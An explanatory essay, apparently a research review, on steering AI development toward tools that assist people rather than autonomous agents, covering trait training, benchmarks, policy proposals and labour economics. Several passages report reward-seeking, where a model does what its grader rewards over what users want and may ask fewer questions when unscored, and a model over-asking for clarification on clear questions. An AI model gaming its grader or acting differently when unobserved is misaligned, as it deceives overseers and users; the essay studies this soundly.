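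The researchers then tried to make the models behave worse. Prompts to play a harmful character had less effect on the model with trait training. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice, one with trait training and one without. The one with trait training kept much more of its good behaviour outside medicine, but was only somewhat more resistant within medicine. The model without trait training had not had any reinforcement learning, so the extra resistance may have come from reinforcement learning in general.

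Resisting harmful training is also different from resisting a customer who wants the model to act more autonomously. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that their model still responded normally to prompts asking for helpful medical answers, as a useful product should. An instruction to finish a job without asking questions is usually legitimate too, so a model trained this way would probably follow it.

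Other developers may not get equally strong results. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main findings with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, but found much weaker effects in the other models they tried. They suspect that their artificial conversations weren't good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models have less room to improve.

Habits can also pass from one model to the next through distillation. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied how some of Gemini's unwanted behaviour spreads this way. For two such behaviours, including confusion about the date, they found small sets of prompts where removing the examples didn't reduce the behaviour but having a different model write them did. They conclude that once a teacher model has a behaviour, passing it on is relatively easy. A habit of leaving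 decisions to people, or of pressing on alone, might therefore last for several generations of models.

### What spreads from one environment to another

The choice of environments matters less if a model applies what it learns in one environment to all others. Habits do seem to spread widely. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that training a model on health conversations alone made it less deceptive in other areas, and that training on the full set of conversations improved scores on 44 of 53 benchmarks.

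CollabLLM also asked for clarification more often on tasks it wasn't trained on, even when the question was already clear. After training only on coding conversations, the model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions about short texts, up from 16%. But it also answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

Skills may transfer less easily. In *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, Zhang and Khattab (2026) argue that developers keep adding environments because models are still poor at combining familiar skills to solve new kinds of problem, so each new area needs its own training data. If so, a laboratory that bought fewer environments for long solo tasks would get a weaker agent, even if its assistant improved. This supports the counterfactual claim, since work on one ability wouldn't automatically produce the other. But Zhang and Khattab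 also report that the right software around a model can break unfamiliar jobs into familiar steps, which would let an agent make better use of skills it learned elsewhere.

Most laboratories will probably train models in both kinds of environment, and a model need not end up with a compromise between the two. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning often works by selecting strategies already present in a model, and that it can select different strategies for different problems. A model could therefore learn to consult the user in a chat and to continue alone when no user is present. OpenAI's results also suggest that a company could change a model's habits, and so improve its assistance, with a small part of its training. That would leave 95% of the training for everything else, including autonomy.

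Training a model on a large mix of environments may also weaken what it learns from any one of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes mathematically why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward and doing that.

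Suppose a model trains for 1,000 rounds in a single environment that rewards asking the user. A habit of asking and a habit of pleasing the grader are both rewarded in all 1,000 rounds. If the developer instead spreads the rounds evenly over 100 environments and only one rewards asking, the habit of asking is rewarded in ten rounds, while pleasing the grader is still rewarded in all 1,000. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, likewise implies that enough variety in environments can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

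The experimental evidence is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model that their grader would reward one thing while their users or developers wanted another, and found that versions from later in training were more likely to do what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in a similar experiment on the open model Olmo 3.

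If reward-seeking develops, a shared environment could produce a model that consults people only because its grader rewards questions. Such a model might score well with every user simulator but stop asking when a conversation appears to be unscored. Developers could test for this by telling a model that a conversation won't affect its score and checking whether it asks fewer questions.

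## If no capability serves only people, what can differential development still target?

If the critics are right that every skill that makes a better assistant also makes a somewhat better agent, people who favour differential development need targets other than a type of capability. They could still try to change when abilities arrive, hold back a few dangerous ones, or work on the habits, tests, rules and uses that surround a model. The critics argued that an AI can read whatever an assistant writes, that general ability improves both assistants and agents, that agents need to deal with people, and that developers can reuse each other's methods. These arguments apply much less to some of those targets than to others.

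### The order of arrival

Even a capability that everyone will eventually have can reach some users first. A foundation could pay for a forecasting service for governments now, instead of waiting for a company to find it profitable. Suppose, for illustration, that without the grant the service would arrive in month 12, and an AI that can run a research laboratory on its own would arrive in month 24. The grant brings the service forward by five months, but developers learn something from it that brings the autonomous AI forward by one month. Governments then have the service for 16 months before the autonomous AI arrives, instead of 12. They also have one month less for work that no AI can speed up.

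The arguments from general ability and from reuse are both reasons to expect the second date to move. But the lead still grows unless that date moves as far as the first.

Whether anyone can move these dates on purpose is a harder question. Writing for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose. They point out that Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and that lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day.

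Such coincidences show that one inventor's choice rarely matters. They are weaker evidence about the effects of laws and large sums of money, which influence many inventors at once. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. That delay is short in the history of technology, but it is as long as the whole period in the example above.

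### Holding back automated research

An assistant has little need to work unattended for days or to design its own successor, so developers might hold back these abilities without making assistants much less useful. William MacAskill's proposal for Forethought focuses on automated AI research. He expects that once AI can do all the work of improving AI, progress will become extremely fast. People would then have little time to respond, and a small lead could give one company or country decisive power.

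MacAskill would give an international AI project a monopoly only on training that exceeds a threshold of computing power and also aims at one of two dangerous results: AI that could meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, or AI that could produce potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still build large models for other purposes. Earlier proposals usually gave such a project control of all training above the threshold.

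MacAskill describes two versions. In the first, a company needs permission for any training run above the threshold. To get it, the company must be trusted, accept oversight and agree not to make AI much better at AI research. In the second, companies need no permission, but it is illegal to make a model above the threshold that is much better at AI research. He considers the first version more restrictive and the second riskier.

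Only a handful of companies can afford such large training runs, so the project could watch them closely. It could test a model's abilities regularly during training and require the company to employ some of the project's supervisors. A company that cheated would risk exposure by a whistleblower, a ban on further training or even prison for those responsible. MacAskill doesn't think the law would have to define the prohibited abilities precisely, since laws against financial fraud work without listing every kind of fraud.

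The comparison with fraud is weaker than it looks, because fraud requires intent, whereas a company could unintentionally produce an AI that is good at machine-learning research by raising general ability. That research also involves a lot of programming, and SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) describes coding as one of the most lucrative uses of AI. MacAskill assumes that companies could still make large profits without the prohibited ability, which seems doubtful unless regulators can distinguish an excellent coding assistant from an AI researcher. A reader of the proposal asked how anyone would draw that line.

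MacAskill also admits that third parties might fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one. Fine-tuning needs far less computing power than the original training, so it could easily fall below the threshold unless the law counted both together. A company that keeps its model's weights private can refuse suspicious fine-tuning requests, but nobody can do that for weights that anyone can download. MacAskill accepts that these problems may be too difficult, and has no current plans to continue the research.

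Long unattended operation is easier to limit in a product, where the developer can make the agent stop after a set number of steps, than in the model's weights. Limiting it in the weights would mean less training on long solo tasks, and companies are paying heavily for more. Mechanize sells AI laboratories environments in which models practise jobs such as building a feature or reorganising a large program. SiliconANGLE reported that in August 2026 Google was discussing paying about $1.5 billion to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff. Mechanize had announced a $9.1 million funding round earlier that year.

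### Habits such as stopping to ask

Developers could also train models to stop before an irreversible step, or to bring certain decisions back to a person. These habits add no ability, so the arguments from general ability and reuse are much weaker against them. The argument about AI readers still applies, because a subagent trained this way may consult its orchestrator instead of a person. The main weakness is that customers who don't want the habit can often remove it with one line of instructions.

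*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers about tasks from their own occupations. The workers rated each task on a five-level scale, from an AI handling it alone to an AI that can't function without continuous human involvement. The middle level, equal partnership, was the most common choice in 45.2% of the 104 occupations. But workers were also positive about automating 46.1% of the tasks, most often because it would free their time for more valuable work. On some tasks they would probably welcome an agent that stops to ask for their input, while on others they would find it annoying.

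The partnership figure may also overstate how much workers want to stay involved. Workers were asked how much collaboration a task would need to be done effectively, so their answers partly reflect what they thought AI could do in early 2025. Some may since have decided that AI needs less help.

Employers and investors have more influence than workers over what companies build, and their priorities can differ. Shao and colleagues matched start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator to the tasks their products covered. In 41% of the matches, workers had little desire for AI to automate the task.

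### Scoring people and AI together

Benchmarks give developers targets, and most benchmarks test AI alone. Prominent examples measure how long a task a model can complete without help. In *Position*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) call for more "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* explains that the designers of such a test must specify who takes part, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result.

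The lab writes a team's performance as Y = f(K, L), where K is the AI's computing budget and L is minutes of human time. With L at 0, the formula gives the AI's score when it works alone, and with K at 0 it gives the person's. Suppose two models have the invented scores below, and a person working alone for an hour scores 50.

| | No human time | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 72 | 74 |
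| Model B | 60 | 74 | 82 |

A solo benchmark would rank A first, although B is better for anyone who can spare ten minutes to help. Each minute of help adds 0.2 points to A's score and 1.4 to B's. The lab recommends reporting this marginal value of human time, but the measure would be a poor training target. If B scored only 40 alone and still 74 with help, the measure would rise to 3.4 points per minute, though nobody would be better off. Developers would do better to compete on the score that a person and a system reach together with a fixed amount of human time. Fixing the time would also remove the reward for saving effort by leaving the person out.

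Such tests are rare partly because they are expensive, hard to reproduce and unfamiliar to many machine-learning teams. The lab is still preparing its own. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 experienced programmers on tasks with vague requirements, complicated diagrams and poorly documented old code. Models alone passed 0.67% of the time, people alone 18.89%, and people with AI 31.11%.

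The researchers built much of that gap into the test. They accepted a type of task only if a standard model solved at most one of 20 versions and each leading model solved at most one of ten. They also added tedious work and time pressure to hold back people working without AI. The results show that a person and an AI together can do much better than either alone on some tasks, but not how common those tasks are. Newer models may solve many of them without help.

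*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that assisting with work differs from doing it. Models performed seven realistic work tasks and also wrote guidance for a weaker model performing the same tasks. AI judges compared the results without knowing which model had produced them. The models' rankings at doing the work and at assisting were only modestly correlated, and on five of the seven tasks, the model that did the work best was not the best assistant. On three tasks, the weaker model did best with no guidance.

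A customer who picks an assistant by its solo scores may therefore choose badly, and publishing assistance scores alongside them could change which models customers buy. But the worker that received guidance in *CentaurBench* was an AI. An orchestrator writes the same kind of guidance for a cheap subagent, so a company that trained its models to do well on this test might mainly get better agent teams. The test needs human workers if it is to encourage models that assist people.

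Safety researchers already have some experience testing a person and an AI together. *AI evaluation with humans* points out that this is essentially what tests of dangerous capabilities do, such as those that check whether a model could help someone design a bioweapon. A high team score is bad when the person wants to do harm.

### Interfaces, rules and access

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) imagine different AI tools for maintaining aircraft. One is meant to let "any kid with a screwdriver" follow its directions until robots can take over. Another helps a trained technician by analysing photographs and diagnostic data, recommending tests and generating realistic practice cases. Both tools need an AI that understands aircraft faults, but only the second makes the technician's skill more valuable. The economists accept that pro-worker AI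 is "not a fundamentally distinct technology" and call it a distinct vision for using technology. So even if the critics are right that no capability serves only people, developers could still target tools that make workers' skills more valuable.

Acemoglu and colleagues also describe a real case from a Chinese delivery platform. Its couriers had to phone customers to get into buildings, so hearing-impaired couriers completed fewer orders and got more bad reviews. In 2024 the platform added to its app a chatbot that converted speech to text and text to speech during calls. The difference in reviews disappeared, and the hearing-impaired couriers, who typically had more experience, began to outperform the others. An autonomous agent could already have used speech software, so adding it to the couriers' app gave agents essentially nothing new.

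Permissions and liability can also keep a person involved without any change to the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a human reviewer costs £30 per job and prevents a 1% chance of a £5,000 loss to a customer. A company that isn't liable for the loss saves £30 by dropping the reviewer. A liable company would save the same £30 but lose an average of £50 per job, so it keeps the reviewer. If a better model cuts the risk to 0.5%, the average loss falls to £25, and even a liable company will drop the reviewer. Liability therefore becomes a weaker target as models' general ability improves. A legal requirement for human approval would last longer, though the approval may become a formality.

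Governments have more direct influence over what they pay for. Acemoglu and colleagues note that American public insurance programmes paid for 43% of the country's $4.9 trillion health spending in 2023, and suggest that these programmes could pay for care that nurse practitioners and other non-physicians provide with AI support. Such payments can work quickly. In 2009 Congress introduced incentives and penalties to get hospitals to use electronic health records, and the share that had them rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade.

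Who gets access also matters. Greenblatt proposes that everyone should have a loyal AI representative that advises them and acts on their instructions. It could, for example, warn shareholders that they were losing control of a company. A commenter objected that a representative would come either too early or too late. Until AI is very capable, corporations with skilled legal teams would get more out of it than ordinary people, and by the time skill no longer matters, ordinary people may already have lost their power. Another commenter worried about a person represented by one old model while the government runs tens of thousands of better ones. Both objections concern inequality between people, which relative uplift doesn't measure because it compares people with agents.

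### Forecasts, policy and negotiation

Funders could favour fields where people make decisions using AI's output, rather than favouring a skill. In its proposal, Forethought calls AI's abilities in these fields "artificial wisdom" and includes forecasting, policy analysis and help with negotiating agreements. MacAskill wants AI to become superhuman in these fields, as it already is in chess, before more general or dangerous systems arrive. Governments could offer grants and prizes, or promise in advance to buy access to any AI that meets a set standard.

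Forecasting is a difficult case for this approach because agents also plan with forecasts. A rational agent chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if it takes the action, and U(o) is how good that outcome would be. Every P is a forecast. A well-founded probability of 30% is as useful to a planning agent as to a minister, so the argument about AI readers applies almost in full.

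However, a planning agent mostly needs to predict the results of its own actions, such as whether a program will still run after the agent edits a file, while forecasting tournaments cover public events. The forecasting company Mantic uses the example question *Will the United States attack Venezuela before 2026?* The answer would help a diplomat or an agent that trades oil, but not an agent that repairs software. How much agents gain from better forecasts of public events therefore depends on their jobs.

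Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how Mantic trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The model earned more reward for giving the true outcome a higher probability. Training raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 0. Giving every event the 18.8% chance suggested by the previous tournament would score 22.3, so the model's lead over that rule grew from 16.3 points to 23.5.

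Narrow training clearly worked, but it only made the model as good as the best general models, which as far as Mantic knows had no special training in forecasting. Mantic also attributes the recent progress in AI forecasting mainly to better general models. Both points support the argument from general ability, since a government that waited for better general models might have got equally good forecasts. Mantic's system also uses research agents to gather information before the model predicts, so better agents may produce better forecasts. By March 2026, according to Mantic, the best AI systems rivalled the top human forecasters in the Metaculus Cup, a major contest. People's role in forecasting may increasingly be to choose the questions and act on the answers.

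Policy analysis is more specific to people, because an agent has no official power to pass laws. But an agent that lobbies could use it to find arguments that would persuade legislators.

The argument that agents need to deal with people applies more strongly to negotiation than to the other two. Suppose a seller would accept £80 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to £100. An AI mediator that can estimate both limits might propose £90, which leaves both better off. The same AI working for the buyer would offer £80. MacAskill's version, in which AI helps rival countries find agreements that benefit both, is attractive because each country gains even if the other has the same AI. But to get that benefit, somebody has to build the mediator, not just make AI better at negotiating.

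### Can anyone steer the market?

These targets all assume that people can influence companies' choices about which kinds of AI to build and use. Economists disagree about whether this is possible, and about whether "augmenting" and "automating" are useful labels. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) warned against focusing too much on AI that imitates people, because such AI tends to replace workers and weaken their bargaining power.

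In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply that automating one person's task can augment someone else. A navigation app, for example, automates the route-finding that only experienced taxi drivers used to do well, so many more people can work as drivers. In the economists' model, workers with ordinary skills gain when AI takes over the specialised part of a job. According to the Rotman School of Management's summary, wages may instead fall if all the workers are already skilled.

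Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026) extends the argument to workers who lose some of their own tasks to automation, which can free them to concentrate on the tasks that remain. Suppose a job has two essential tasks, and multiplying the quality of each gives the quality of the result. Suppose also, with invented figures, that a worker who splits the day between them does each at 50% quality, for 25% overall. If an AI does one task at 60%, the worker can spend all day on the other and do it at 100%, for 60% overall. An AI that did both at 60% would reach only 36%.

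Automating a task has made this worker much more productive, so a policy against automation would have been a mistake. But if the AI improves to 95% on both tasks, the job reaches 95% with the worker and about 90% without them. Few companies would pay a salary for that difference. Gans accepts that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible.

Barnett and colleagues expect the market to reach full automation, and call the choice between agents and tools a "false choice". They argue that a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only the room they are in, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They expect AI to augment workers only while its abilities are limited. Mechanize profits from automation, but so do its customers, and Google's reported offer is some evidence that the market pressure is real.

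Their essay also suggests when steering might work. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas were adequate substitutes, but nuclear weapons had no substitute and spread despite efforts to stop them. By that reasoning, people can steer AI wherever a worker with an AI assistant is nearly as good as an autonomous agent. That may be true of work that depends on someone's authority or personal relationships, but it is less likely for work like cleaning rooms, where the advantage of robots is their number. Barnett and colleagues also concede that delaying a technology may be possible, which is all that some kinds of differential development need.

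Acemoglu and colleagues argue that companies don't simply adopt the most productive technology. Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere because a company depends on their knowledge, which gives its owners a reason to replace them even if output falls. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a product brings in £100, of which the workers get £60 and the owners £40. An automated version brings in only £95, but the machines cost £45, so the owners get £50. If the workers could earn only £35 elsewhere, society is £65 better off when the company employs them and £50 better off when it uses the machines. Automation therefore gains the owners £10 but leaves society as a whole £15 worse off.

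Acemoglu and colleagues add that AI companies already have business models built on selling automation, and that an ideology centred on building machines that outperform people at everything draws effort away from other uses.

Gans, in *WTF is pro-Worker AI* (2026), finds this unconvincing. Acemoglu and colleagues define pro-worker technology as making human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do, but skills are usually valuable because they are scarce. Universal literacy made reading less of an advantage, and nobody calls that anti-worker. Gans also complains that their paper doesn't clearly connect its policies to a market failure. This seems too strong, since the example of the owners does describe one, but it is hard to see how some of the proposed remedies, such as looser occupational licensing, would correct it.

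A bigger weakness is the claim that AI will usually be better at collaborating than at automating because an automatic system has to be nearly flawless. An unreliable agent can be very useful if it can try many times and easily check its own attempts, as AI systems now do in mathematics and programming. In February 2026 Acemoglu and colleagues also doubted that AI would soon outperform people at most work. The sooner such AI arrives, the less time their policies have to take effect. Their case for steering is therefore strongest in work such as teaching and nursing, where results are slow to check and governments already pay much of the cost.

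### Is the effort better spent elsewhere?

Douglas wanted more tools like the code editor Cursor, but Greenblatt doesn't consider them a good development for anyone worried about people losing power. Companies already have huge incentives to make people with AI more productive, so a charity's money adds little, and Greenblatt doubts that such tools would keep people useful for much longer. Greenblatt would rather work on loyal AI representatives, outside access for fine-tuning, and public awareness of what AI can do. These ideas came from about an hour and a half of work, and they address the loss of economic power, which Greenblatt considers a less serious danger than misaligned AI.

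Greenblatt's alternatives overlap with access as a target. The objection is mainly to spending money on making people more productive, and it is much weaker against giving people a say in how others use AI.

*The Intelligence Curse* is an essay on how AI could leave most people without economic power. One of its co-authors argued in a comment that the race towards autonomous AI is partly a product of culture and past choices, and guessed that their share is closer to 50% than 5%. On this view, computer interfaces would be much worse today if Steve Jobs had never lived, and progress in how people work with machines may depend just as heavily on a few people now. Slower progress would give society longer to understand what is happening. It would also let people achieve more with AI before it can replace them, which would leave them in a stronger position when it does. The co-author agrees that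 helping people matters less if progress is very fast.

A short delay could still be valuable if it comes late. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* argues that a developer able to halt work for just a few months at a time would have a great advantage in keeping control while AI is rapidly improving itself. As an invented example, suppose that the amount of work people can do with AI each month doubles every six months, and that full automation would arrive after two years. A three-month delay would let people do about 44% more work in total before full automation, because the extra months come when their AI is most powerful. For work that AI can't speed up, such as building trust between governments, the same delay adds only 12.5%.
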